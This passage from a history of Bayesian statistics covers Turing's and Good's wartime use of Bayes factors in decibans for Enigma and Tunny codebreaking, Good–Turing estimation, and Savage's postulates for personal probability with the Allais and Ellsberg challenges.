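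Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them. One deciban multiplies them by about 5/4, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.56. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) wrote that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person could notice.

Wrinch and Jeffreys had already published the formula in 1921, but Jeffreys nearly always set the prior odds at evens, so the factor and the posterior odds were equal. Turing had probably worked it out independently. When Good asked him whether it was really Bayes' theorem, he answered "I suppose so".

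Turing was also untroubled by guesswork in the prior. In one example, three messages of a new kind all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. To judge whether this is a rule of the cipher, he guessed a chance of 1/500 that a cipher would fix two neighbouring letters, and 1/15 that they would be in these places. The chance that the letters would be V and G is 1/676, which makes the prior about 1 in 5 million. Without a rule, all three messages would have VG there with probability 1/676³, or 1 in 309 million, so the odds on a rule are about 60 to 1. If the first guess was wrong by a factor of ten, the odds are 6 to 1 or 600 to 1, and a fourth message with the same letters would make a rule almost certain in either case. Turing was more worried that the calculation allowed only two theories. VG might be fixed for that day alone, or be one of four permitted pairs.

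### Scoring two messages

The German navy enciphered its messages on the Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the substitution with every letter. Operators installed three wheels from a set of eight, so there were 336 possible wheel orders. The Bombe, the codebreakers' electromechanical testing machine, needed about 20 minutes for each order, or 112 hours for them all. Turing invented a way to identify the right-hand wheel by hand, which left the Bombe 42 orders to test, or 14 hours' work. The method used sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so the codebreakers called it Banburismus and named the ban after it.

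Banburismus depended on finding two messages that overlapped, meaning that the machine had gone through the same series of positions for part of each. The distance between their starting points gave clues to where the right-hand wheel had turned the wheel next to it, and the position at which it did so differed from wheel to wheel. To find this distance, the codebreakers slid one message along the other and assessed whether each alignment was right.

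When the alignment is right, the two letters in each column have gone through the same substitution, so they match exactly where the original German letters matched. Two letters from German naval messages match about once in 17 times, because some letters are much more common than others. When the alignment is wrong, they match once in 26 times. A matching pair therefore gives a factor of (1/17)/(1/26) = 1.53 in favour of the alignment, or +1.845 decibans. A pair that does not match gives a factor of (16/17)/(25/26) = 0.979, or −0.093 decibans.

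In a companion paper, *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* (Turing, 2015), Turing described two messages that overlap by 105 letters, of which 23 match. For a typical pair the codebreakers had 50 alignments to try. If exactly one is right and all are equally probable beforehand, the prior odds on each are 1/49:

| | Number | Decibans each | Total decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of 1/49 | | | −16.9 |
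| Matching letters | 23 | +1.845 | +42.4 |
| Non-matching letters | 82 | −0.093 | −7.6 |
| Posterior odds | | | +17.9 |

A total of 17.9 decibans means odds of about 60 to 1 in favor. With 12 matches, still three times as many as chance would produce, the total would be −3.4 decibans, or odds of about 2 to 1 against.

Most right alignments score much worse than this. An overlap of 105 letters has six matches on average if the alignment is right and four if it is wrong, so the average right alignment scores only about 2 decibans. Naval messages had at most 200 letters, and even a full overlap would score about 4, far too little to overcome a prior of −16.9. Turing got more evidence from the same letters by scoring runs of matches. When a common word such as EINS ("one") falls in the same place in both messages, four letters match in a row. A run of four at a given place happens by chance once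 in 457,000 times, but far more often in real text. To find out how often, he proposed writing a large stock of deciphered messages round a circle and comparing it with itself in every position, using punched-card machines for the sorting. Each length of run then had its own score. He considered a run of eight such certain evidence of a right alignment that he did not need statistics for it.

Good's first contribution was a modest change to how the clerks recorded scores. They were using decibans to one decimal place, and he suggested whole numbers of half-decibans, so that most scores had a single digit. He calculated that the rounding would lose little information, and he thought that the change halved the work.

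### When a rare result is weak evidence

In September 1943 Good moved to a section that worked on Tunny, a cipher machine for the German army's teleprinters. One step was to find which of 1,271 possible settings of two wheels was right. For each setting, an early electronic computer called Colossus produced a string of 0s and 1s and counted the 1s. About half the digits were 1s if the setting was wrong, and slightly more than half if it was right.

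A wrong setting scored four standard deviations above the average for wrong settings about once in 30,000 times. When the best setting scored this high, the section at first divided 30,000 by 1,271 and took the odds to be 23 to 1 on. Good and two colleagues corrected this to about 3 to 1 in their 1945 internal history, and noted that staff had been spending time on settings they trusted too much.

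The mistake was to use the probability of a score at least that high, as a significance test does. In a string of 1,080 digits, a score of four standard deviations is a count of 606. If the right setting produces 55 per cent 1s, it makes a count of exactly 606 about 2,500 times as probable as a wrong setting does. The figure of 30,000 is much larger because it also includes higher counts, which would have been stronger evidence. Dividing 2,500 by the 1,270 wrong settings gives odds of about 2 to 1, though the exact figure depends on how well the wrong settings scored. In 1,000 simulated trials, Zabell found average odds of 2.97.

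This is good evidence that Bayes factors are useful, but weaker evidence for personal probability. Fisher, who allowed priors based on random draws from a known population, could have accepted treating the 1,271 settings as equally probable, but he would have objected to Turing's guess about VG.

The problems also suited hand calculation, because each hypothesis usually gave the data a definite probability. If a hypothesis covers several possibilities, its Bayes factor is the average of their Bayes factors, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose two thirds of an operator's messages are weather reports, and a piece of evidence has a factor of 6 if the message is a weather report and 0.5 if it is not. The overall factor is then (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 0.5), or about 4.17. Turing noticed a special case of this rule and Good proved it in general. When the possibilities form a continuous range,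 however, the average becomes an integral. The integral is easy with one unknown, as in Jeffreys's test of whether the drug's chance of recovery is exactly one half, but with many unknowns the codebreakers would have been no more able to calculate it than anyone else.

### Three inventors of sequential testing

Because weights of evidence add up, an investigator can stop as soon as the total is decisive. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good credits Turing with a sequential testing rule, under which the investigator accepts a hypothesis when the total passes an upper threshold, rejects it when the total falls below a lower one, and otherwise collects more data.

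Suppose the doctors are deciding whether a patient's chance of recovery on the drug is 0.8 or 0.5. Each recovery adds 2.0 decibans in favour of 0.8, and each failure subtracts 4.0. If they start at even odds and want odds of 19 to 1 either way, they stop at +12.8 or −12.8 decibans. Seven recoveries or four failures in a row would end the trial. Seven recoveries and three failures add up to 2.4 decibans, so the doctors would continue.

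Turing also wanted to know in advance how much evidence Banburismus would produce. He found that if the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis, measured in decibans, follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about three times the square root of its mean. A procedure that yields 16 decibans on average therefore has a standard deviation of 12, and about one time in six it yields less than 4.

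The British statistician George Barnard reached the same kind of test at the Ministry of Supply, where he used it to choose between lots of manufactured goods. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalled that he described the method to Barnard in confidence during the war and learned that Barnard was already using it. Barnard later had no memory of the conversation. Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, also invented the method independently and took the mathematics much further. Turing had seen that one could estimate how many observations it would take to reach a threshold, but Wald worked out the theory.

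Only Turing's version of sequential testing began with prior odds. Wald chose his thresholds to limit how often the test would err in repeated use, and Barnard's 1946 paper on industrial inspection also used no prior. If Wald allowed a 5 per cent risk of each kind of error, his thresholds would be about +12.8 and −12.8 decibans, which match the doctors' thresholds above because the doctors started at even odds. For one of the 50 alignments in Banburismus, Turing would need 12.8 decibans plus another 16.9 to overcome the prior. Albers (2017), in *The statistician Alan Turing*, notes that the Bayesian and frequentist tests coincide in many common situations. Frequentists could therefore adopt sequential testing without accepting the rest of Turing's views on evidence.

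### The chance of something new

At the start of each naval message, the operator chose a group of three letters from a book that listed all 17,576 possible groups, and disguised it with one of nine tables. The codebreakers eventually had the tables but did not know which one was in use. Operators tended to choose from the tops of pages, which made some groups more popular than others, so the codebreakers undid the disguise with each table in turn and looked for the one that gave the most popular groups. To score the results, they needed a probability for every group, including those they had never seen. The obvious estimate, the share of past messages in which a group appeared, is zero for an unseen group, so a single new group would have ruled out the correct table.

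Turing's solution works for any collection of types, such as species or words. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies. Twenty species appear once each, six appear twice, three appear three times, and two common species account for the other 59 butterflies. The estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is the number of species seen once divided by the sample size, which is 20/100, or 0.20.

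To see why, remove one of the 100 butterflies at random and ask whether its species is among the other 99. It is missing only if the butterfly was the sole member of its species, which has probability 20/100. The same reasoning gives a probability for the species already seen. The removed butterfly comes from a species with one other member in the sample with probability 12/100. Sharing this among the 20 species seen once gives each a probability of 0.006, in place of the obvious 0.01. In general, if nᵣ species have each appeared r times in a sample of N, the estimate for each of them is

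(r + 1) nᵣ₊₁ / (N nᵣ)

Applied to the raw counts, the formula wrongly gives a probability of zero to species that appeared three times, because no species in the sample appeared four times. In his 1953 paper on the method, now known as Good–Turing estimation, Good smoothed the counts to avoid such results. With George Toulmin, he later estimated how many new species a larger sample would contain. Good thought dictionary makers and language teachers should use this work, because it shows how large a vocabulary someone needs to understand, say, 98 per cent of a text.

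The formula also has a Bayesian derivation. Let θ be the frequency of a species, and let the prior be the distribution of θ among all species. In a large sample, a rare species appears r times with probability close to e^(−Nθ)(Nθ)ʳ/r!. Multiplying this by θ gives (r + 1)/N times the probability of r + 1 appearances. After averaging both over the prior,

mean of θ after r appearances = [(r + 1)/N] × P(r + 1 appearances) / P(r appearances)

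The two probabilities on the right are normalizing constants, and computing them normally requires a known prior and an integral. Here the sample provides estimates of them, nᵣ₊₁ and nᵣ. The American statistician Herbert Robbins named this approach *empirical Bayes* in the 1950s, and Good later described Turing's formula as an example of it. The prior is a fact about the population of species that statisticians can learn from the data, so nobody has to state a personal opinion. That makes the method easier for frequentists to accept, but it works only when there are many similar unknowns to learn from.

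### Thirty years of silence

Staff at Bletchley had to say that they worked for the Foreign Office, even after the war. Good taught at Manchester from 1945 to 1948, then returned to secret work until 1959 at Government Communications Headquarters, the successor to Bletchley's organization. He credited Turing when he published Turing's statistical ideas but did not mention their origin at Bletchley. In his 1950 book he explained decibans by analogy with acoustics and did not mention Banbury. His 1953 paper omitted the usual note of the author's employer.

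Britain began to allow accounts of its wartime codebreaking in 1974, and Good first spoke in public about Bletchley on 28 April 1976, when he could discuss the computers but not the methods. He described Turing's statistics in 1979, still without explaining Banburismus, and revealed only in 2000 that the species formula had helped to break the Enigma. Secrecy had prevented him from answering the criticism that Bayesian statistics was a theory without applications, which Zabell heard an audience member put to him at a conference in 1971.

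### Probabilities within bounds

Good drafted *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946. He treated probability as a reasonable degree of belief, but did not expect people to know their beliefs exactly. He thought they could often judge that one thing is more probable than another, or that a probability lies between two limits. A person uses the theory to derive further judgements from these, and revises the original judgements if the new ones look wrong or contradict one another.

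A doctor might know that a drug gives patients either a 0.8 or a 0.5 chance of recovery, but be able to say only that the probability of its being 0.8 is between 0.3 and 0.6. If 7 of 10 patients recover, the Bayes factor in favour of 0.8 is 1.72, which moves the limits to 0.42 and 0.72. If 70 of 100 recover, the factor is 224 and the limits are 0.990 and 0.997. The initial vagueness hardly matters after the larger trial, but after the smaller one the doctor cannot say whether 0.8 is more probable than 0.5.

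De Finetti would have made the doctor name one price at which to buy or sell a bet, but Good let the buying and selling prices differ. In his later survey *Weight of Evidence*, Good still called probabilities with upper and lower limits more fundamental than exact ones, though he used exact ones for simplicity. Good's version better describes what people can honestly report. But a theory that accepts a range of priors may give no answer when different priors in the range lead to different answers, whereas de Finetti's always gives one. De Finetti also thought physical probabilities were no more real than witches, while Good was willing to speak of them.

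To narrow the limits, Good recommended imagining results. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability that someone can read minds at one in a thousand million million, and that this person then correctly names the colour, red or black, of 20 playing cards in a row, with cheating ruled out. A perfect mind-reader would be certain to succeed and a guesser would have about one chance in a million, so the result multiplies the odds on mind-reading by about a million. Given the sceptic's prior, the odds should still be about a thousand million to one against. If the sceptic admits that they would by then think mind-reading about as likely as not, their prior must have been nearer one in a million. The method runs Bayes' theorem backwards, using a posterior that is easy to judge to find a prior that is not. The data have to be imaginary, because adjusting the prior to suit the real data would count them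 twice.

Good's 1952 paper "Rational Decisions" recommended choosing the action with the greatest expected utility, where utility measures how much a person values each result. He also thought the choice should take into account the time and effort of thinking, a principle he later called "type II rationality". For the doctor with limits of 0.42 and 0.72, another day's thought might be worthwhile if the disease is fatal but not if it is a cold. Deciding how much thought is worthwhile also takes thought, which creates a regress, and Good left the stopping point to judgement. The principle gave Bayesians a good reason to use an approximation when the exact integral would take too long.

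It also allowed Good to use significance tests as quick substitutes, which should be checked against a rough Bayes factor. In one example where the check matters, an urn holds 100 balls, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. In 90,000 draws, 45,300 are black, which is two standard deviations more than expected if half the balls are black, so a test at the 5 per cent level rejects an even split. But the nearest alternative, 51 black balls, would produce about 45,900 black draws, and the evidence favours an even split over it by 400 to 1.

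Soon after Brier, Good also proposed a rule for scoring forecasts, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. As with Brier's rule, the best policy is to state one's real belief. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the weight of evidence for one forecaster's probabilities over the other's. A forecaster who is certain that something won't happen, and so gives it zero probability, scores minus infinity if it does. The idea of putting a prior on the prior itself also dates from these years, and became more useful later, in hierarchical models.

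### Publication and reception

Cambridge University Press rejected the book. Good never learned who the referee was, though a colleague had seen the manuscript on Jeffreys's desk. Good was discouraged and left the book alone for months, until Donald Michie, a friend from the Tunny section, told him to take a train to Manchester, fetch the manuscript and send it to someone else. The London firm Charles Griffin published it in 1950.

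Fisher told Good that he found the book interesting, but their relations later became less easy. At a lecture in Cambridge in November 1954, Good remarked that any method that claims to be objective, even Fisher's, throws information away. He meant it largely as a compliment. Fisher, white in the face, told him to keep to the lecturer's subject, and that evening called him an upstart. Savage received the book more warmly, and called on Good in London in 1951 or 1952 while writing his own.

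## Savage: probability derived from preferences, 1945–1961

Savage trained as a mathematician and came to statistics during the war, when he joined the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wald worked there too, and Savage's book began as an attempt to complete Wald's theory, which did not use personal probability. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, argues that as late as 1954 Savage wanted to find a better justification for the usual statistical methods rather than replace them. He did not find one, but in the attempt he proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every result.

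### Wald's rules and the priors behind them

Wald treated every statistical problem as a choice of action. The statistician lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the loss from each action in each state. A *decision rule* specifies which action to take after each possible result of an experiment. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its average loss over many repetitions of the experiment when that state is true.

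Suppose a drug gives patients either a 0.8 or a 0.5 chance of recovery, and doctors must decide whether to adopt it after trying it on one patient. Rejecting the drug if its chance is 0.8 costs 10, and so does adopting it if its chance is 0.5. There are four rules:

| Rule | Risk if the chance is 0.8 | Risk if the chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 0 | 10 |
| Adopt after a recovery | 2 | 5 |
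| Never adopt | 10 | 0 |
| Adopt after a failure | 8 | 5 |

The doctors can dismiss "adopt after a failure", because "adopt after a recovery" has a lower risk in one state and the same risk in the other. No such comparison settles the choice among the remaining rules. Wald usually suggested the *minimax* rule, which makes the largest risk as small as possible. Of these four rules, "adopt after a recovery" is the minimax choice, with a largest risk of 5. The doctors can reduce that to 3.85 by choosing at random, following "adopt after a recovery" with probability 10/13 and "never adopt" with probability 3/13. Wald saw that this was like playing against an opponent in the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games, and he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted the doctors to lose.

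A Bayesian would instead average the two risks, weighting each by the prior probability of its state. "Never adopt" has the lowest average risk if the prior probability that the chance is 0.8 is below 5/13 (about 0.38). "Adopt after a recovery" has the lowest between 5/13 and 5/7, and "always adopt" has the lowest above 5/7. No prior makes "adopt after a failure" the best rule.

In 1947 Wald proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, for any rule there is a Bayes rule, or a limit of Bayes rules, whose risk is no higher in any state. He called such a collection of rules a *complete class*, since a statistician loses nothing by ignoring the others.

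This can be seen by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its two risks. Choosing between two rules at random can give any point on the line segment between their points, so the attainable points form a convex region. An unbeaten rule lies on the region's lower left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without entering it. The line's slope fixes the relative weights of the two risks. Scaled to add up to one, these weights are a prior for which the rule has the lowest average risk. The minimax mixture lies on the edge between "never adopt" and "adopt after a recovery", so it is a Bayes rule for a prior of 5/13.

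When there are infinitely many states, an estimate can be a limit of Bayesian estimates without being one itself. For example, to estimate a quantity from measurements with normally distributed errors, most people take the average. Under squared loss, no prior that is a genuine probability distribution gives exactly this estimate, but a sufficiently wide one gives an estimate arbitrarily close to it.

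Nobody has to believe in the prior weight of 5/13, because the doctors choose the rule for its risks and the prior only follows from that choice. They could choose a rule with quite different weights for the next drug. Wald said that he used priors "merely as mathematical tools", and he thought that in many problems a prior either did not exist or was unknown. His theorem allowed frequentists to use Bayes' theorem to find good rules and then judge those rules by how often they err.

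### Joining Wald to de Finetti

In a review of Wald's 1950 book, Savage objected to how Wald measured loss. Suppose a patient has either a severe or a mild form of a disease. In the severe form, the patient will lose 10 years of life with surgery and 11 with drugs. In the mild form, the patient will lose 5 years with surgery and none with drugs. A doctor who minimizes the largest average loss must always operate. No fallible test for the mild form could change this, because treating any severe cases with drugs would raise the largest average loss above 10 years. Savage instead counted only the years lost beyond those lost under the better treatment for each form. By that measure, the loss is one year for treating a severe case with drugs and five for operating on a mild one, so the doctor would take the test into account.

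Even then, it was not clear why one person with some opinion about which state is likely should guard against the worst one. In an abstract for a 1949 meeting of the Econometric Society, Savage proposed to use de Finetti's idea of probability and hoped to unite it with Wald's theory. De Finetti's theory also seemed incomplete to him, because it gave no reason to randomize experiments, as statisticians routinely did.

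According to Fienberg, Savage and de Finetti had been exchanging work since the late 1940s, and de Finetti cited the abstract in his Berkeley paper. De Finetti could write to Savage in Italian because Savage read it. After Savage spent the academic year 1958–59 in Rome, they wrote each other dozens of letters a year. Savage and Good began corresponding after their meeting in London, and Savage found an error in a draft on causality that Good sent him.

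Savage also needed a theory of value, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had supplied in the second edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). They assumed that a person can consistently rank lotteries with known probabilities, that no prize is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not change which of the two the person prefers. They proved that such a person chooses as if assigning each prize a number, its *utility*, and picking the lottery with the highest average utility. If the best prize has utility 1 and the worst 0, a prize has utility 0.7 when the person is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best prize and a 0.3 chance of the worst.

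As Pawitan and Lee explain, Savage derived both probabilities and values from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived the values from given probabilities, while de Finetti started with small sums of money as the values and derived the probabilities. Ramsey had sketched a way to derive both in 1926.

### Six eggs and three acts

Savage set out his theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Whether the egg is good or rotten is the *state*. What the cook ends up with is the *consequence*. An *act* assigns a consequence to each state. The numbers in brackets are invented utilities:

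| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (100) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (95) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (75) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (78) | Five-egg omelette (80) |

If the cook thinks the egg has a 0.9 probability of being good, the average utilities are 90 for breaking it into the bowl, 93 for breaking it into the saucer and 78.2 for throwing it away. The bowl is best only if the probability is above 0.94, and throwing the egg away only if it is below 0.23.

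Savage wanted to show that a reasonable cook must have such a probability and such utilities, even if they have never thought of either. He assumed only that the cook has preferences among acts, and that these satisfy seven postulates:

1. The person can compare any two acts. If they like *f* at least as much as *g*, and *g* at least as much as *h*, they like *f* at least as much as *h*.
2. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, it does not matter to the choice between them what that consequence is. Savage called this idea the *sure-thing principle*.
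3. Someone who prefers one consequence to another prefers it in every event that matters to them at all.
4. If a person would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, they would do so whatever the prize.
5. The person prefers some consequence to some other.
6. If a person prefers one act to another, they can divide the states into events so small that changing what either act yields in any one of them, to anything at all, would not reverse the preference.
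7. If a person likes every possible consequence of *g* at least as much as the whole act *f*, they like *g* at least as much as *f*. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

Pawitan and Lee illustrate the sure-thing principle with bets on a race between three horses:

| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
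| On B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A person who would rather bet on A than on B must also prefer a bet on "A or C" to a bet on "B or C". Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if C happens, so the choice depends only on A and B.

Savage introduced the principle with the example of a businessman thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily. But the businessman compares only two acts, buying and not buying, whereas the postulate relates two separate choices. As Pawitan and Lee point out, his story illustrates the weaker principle that an act that is better in every state is better overall. Someone could accept that principle and still doubt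 the postulate.

### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

In Savage's theory, someone considers rain more probable than snow if they would rather win a prize when it rains than when it snows. The postulates on prizes ensure that there is a prize worth winning and that this preference does not depend on which prize it is. The sure-thing principle makes the ranking of events behave like a ranking of probabilities. Someone who would rather bet on horse A than on horse B would also rather bet on "A or C" than on "B or C", just as adding the same number to two probabilities leaves the larger one larger.

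A ranking of a few events does not determine their exact probabilities. Suppose a person thinks A more likely to win than B, and B more likely than C, but thinks A more likely to lose than to win. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 fit these opinions, and so do 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Savage needed small events to choose between such sets of numbers. Suppose the person also considers the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses equally probable. If they would rather bet on A than on any 409 of these results, but would rather bet on any 410 than on A, the probability of A lies between 0.3994 and 0.4004. With twenty tosses the gap would be about one millionth. Savage's postulate on small events lets the person divide the states as finely as necessary, so he did not have to assume a coin. He proved that exactly one probability distribution agrees with the ranking. Like de Finetti, he required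 probabilities to add up only over finite collections of events.

The sure-thing principle also defines preference "given" an event D as a person's preference between two acts that differ only if D happens. Savage used such comparisons to derive P(B | D) = P(B and D) / P(D), which leads to Bayes' theorem. These comparisons, like de Finetti's called-off bets, do not determine what the person will prefer after learning that D has happened.

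Once events have probabilities, an act with finitely many consequences is a lottery, and Savage could obtain utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's way. If the cook would just exchange a five-egg omelette for a 0.8 chance of a six-egg one and a 0.2 chance of none and five wasted eggs, its utility is 80. The seventh postulate extends this to acts with infinitely many possible consequences, such as estimates of a quantity that can take any value. Pawitan and Lee cite a 2020 proof by Hartmann that it also makes the third postulate redundant. The result is that a person who satisfies the postulates prefers *g* to *f* exactly when

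∫ U(f(s)) dP(s) < ∫ U(g(s)) dP(s)

Here f(s) is the consequence of *f* in state s, P is the person's probability, and U is their utility. P is unique, and U is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

Savage did not think one could find a person's probabilities by asking which of two events they considered more probable, since the answer might have nothing to do with how they behave. Watching real choices would be slow and expensive, and no two situations are quite alike. He preferred to ask people what they would do in a precisely described situation. He meant the postulates to "police" his own decisions "for consistency" and did not expect them to predict what other people would do.

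Wald's theory let the doctors use a rule that suits a prior of 5/13 for one drug and a rule that suits 2/3 for the next, even if they saw no difference between the drugs. Savage's theory rules this out because it requires them to be able to compare every act with every other. Giocoli identifies this requirement as the assumption that no frequentist could accept, because together with Savage's other postulates it commits them to a prior. Good could not have accepted it as a description of real people either, since he thought they often know a probability only within limits. Most of the disagreement about Savage's theorem is about whether a reasonable person may say they can't compare two acts.

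For those who accept the postulates, the theorem justifies having a prior but does not help them choose one. By the postulates, a cook who gives the egg a 0.9 probability of being good is as rational as one who gives it 0.1.

### The unfinished second half

In the rest of the book, Savage tried to show that a person who satisfies his postulates would have good reason to use frequentist methods. The obstacles he saw were that people's probabilities are often vague and that they differ from person to person. He thought Wald's minimax rule could help with both.

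Suppose two doctors must agree on a rule for the drug. The sceptic gives the 0.8 chance a prior probability of 0.3 and the optimist gives it 0.8. The sceptic expects an average loss of 3 from "never adopt", 4.1 from "adopt after a recovery" and 7 from "always adopt". The optimist expects losses of 8, 2.6 and 2. If they settle on "adopt after a recovery", the sceptic gives up 1.1 and the optimist 0.6, compared with their preferred rules. Under "never adopt" the optimist would give up 6, and under "always adopt" the sceptic would give up 4. Savage's *group minimax rule* makes the largest such sacrifice as small as possible. He regarded much of science as decisions by a group, and hoped to derive the standard methods from this rule.

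Savage had some success with point estimation, where the statistician has to name a single value, but he failed with confidence intervals. A doctor must give a patient one dose, and it does not help to know that some procedure would capture the best dose in 95 per cent of samples. Savage decided that such information could at most satisfy "idle curiosity". The book ends with his chapter on intervals and has no conclusion.

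By 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". In his preface to the 1972 edition he wrote that only Freud could explain how his "rash and unfulfilled promise" had survived so many revisions of the manuscript. Savage had tried only one approach, so Giocoli goes too far in thinking the book proved that no justification of the kind Savage wanted could exist. After he turned to Bayesian statistics later in the 1950s, Savage gave a more general reason for abandoning frequentist methods.

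### Allais's lottery

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two choices. Savage later rewrote them as a lottery with 100 tickets, each equally likely to be drawn:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
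| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Most people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a certain half-million. Most also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same, and without those tickets Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. The usual choices therefore violate the sure-thing principle. Fear of risk cannot explain them within Savage's theory, because no utility function for money fits both choices. With the utility of nothing set at zero, choosing Gamble 1 means that 0.11 U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 U($2,500,000), and choosing Gamble 4 means that it is smaller.

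Savage had made the usual choices himself, but after looking at the table he decided he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Pawitan and Lee ask why he did not change his mind about Gamble 1 instead, since the principle requires only that the two choices match.

They also offer an argument for the principle. If all four gambles depend on a single draw, Gambles 1 and 4 together pay the same as Gambles 2 and 3 together, whichever ticket comes up, so it would be irrational to prefer one pair to the other. But people who prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must prefer Gambles 1 and 4 together only if the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its two gambles. The Dutch book argument relies on the same assumption, which is hard to defend when the stakes are this large.

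Another defence of the usual choices is that the zeros in the table stand for different outcomes. Someone who gets nothing from Gamble 2 has given up a certain fortune, while someone who gets nothing from Gamble 4 has merely been unlucky. If regret is part of the consequence, the choices violate no postulate. A follower of Savage can accept this defence, but if people may redescribe the consequences whenever their choices look inconsistent, the postulates no longer rule anything out.

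Savage argued that he was describing how people should choose, so their mistakes could not refute him. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, replies that the argument for the postulates relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. Savage had treated his own change of mind on reflection as evidence for the sure-thing principle, so by the same standard it is evidence against the principle when people reflect and still violate it.

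### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found people whose choices did not fit any set of probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black is more probable than red, because yellow wins in both bets. Allais's subjects, by contrast, knew the probabilities and could at least have believed them.

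In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called this behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and gave a simple rule that produces it. The person takes a weighted average of a bet's expected payoff under their best guess and its expected payoff in the worst case. Suppose the best guess is 30 black balls and the two payoffs have equal weight. A bet on red is then worth $33.30, but a bet on black is worth only $16.70 because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth $66.70 and "red or yellow" $50.

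Pawitan and Lee show how to exploit someone who avoids unknown odds. If that person prices the black ticket at $30 and the "red or yellow" ticket at $65, an opponent can buy both for $95 and is certain to collect $100. The scheme works only if the person will sell tickets at the same prices they would pay for them, which Good did not require. The statistician Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that a person who refuses both sides of some bets can still avoid a sure loss, and Ellsberg used this result in his defence.

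The evidence on whether people change their minds was mixed. The Harvard statistician Howard Raiffa found that his subjects obeyed the principle once he presented the problem differently, and he concluded that they needed teaching. The economist William Fellner explained both sides impartially to his subjects, and many very intelligent ones kept to their choices.

Savage never answered Ellsberg in print. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, read Savage's letters to find out what he thought. Ellsberg had tested Savage in February 1958 and counted him among those who deliberately violated the postulates. Zappia found no letter in which Savage denied it. In March 1962 Savage told de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument, though he found it hard to think clearly about the subject. Two months later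 he wrote to Fellner that Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on Savage's own book as a guide to how people should choose. When Fellner pressed him, Savage admitted in June 1963 that his assumptions were unsatisfactory in some ways. He did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones, but he hoped he would "not be blind to a better system".

Savage was franker with de Finetti about vagueness. In 1961 he wrote that he could not give even a roughly definite probability of total war in the near future. In 1964 he said that their joint claim that anyone who acts without a prior risks unnecessary loss seemed "somewhat exaggerated".

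Zappia concludes that Savage held back mainly because his critics had no postulates to replace his. The letters support this, but they are better evidence of his doubts than of what would have satisfied him. In 1989, eighteen years after Savage's death, David Schmeidler published postulates that allow for Ellsberg's choices.

### Small worlds

Strictly, Savage's theory applies to a person who chooses once among plans for their whole life, using a list of states that leaves out nothing relevant. Savage knew that nobody could do this. In practice people consider a *small world*, such as the omelette with its two states, and ignore the rest.

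A consequence in a small world is still uncertain in a larger one. Suppose the cook thinks the sixth egg is equally likely to be good or rotten. If it is rotten, the refrigerator has failed and there is nothing else to eat, so any meal is worth twice as much. Offered a choice between a free dinner if the egg is good and a free dinner if it is rotten, the cook will choose the second. If all the prizes are meals, the cook's choices can satisfy all seven postulates, and Savage's method will give a probability of 2/3 that the egg is rotten. Probabilities of 1/2, with meals worth double if the egg is rotten, lead to the same choices as probabilities of 2/3 for rotten and 1/3 for good with equal values, so we cannot tell from choices between meals which probabilities the cook has. Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that each consequence is worth the same in every state.

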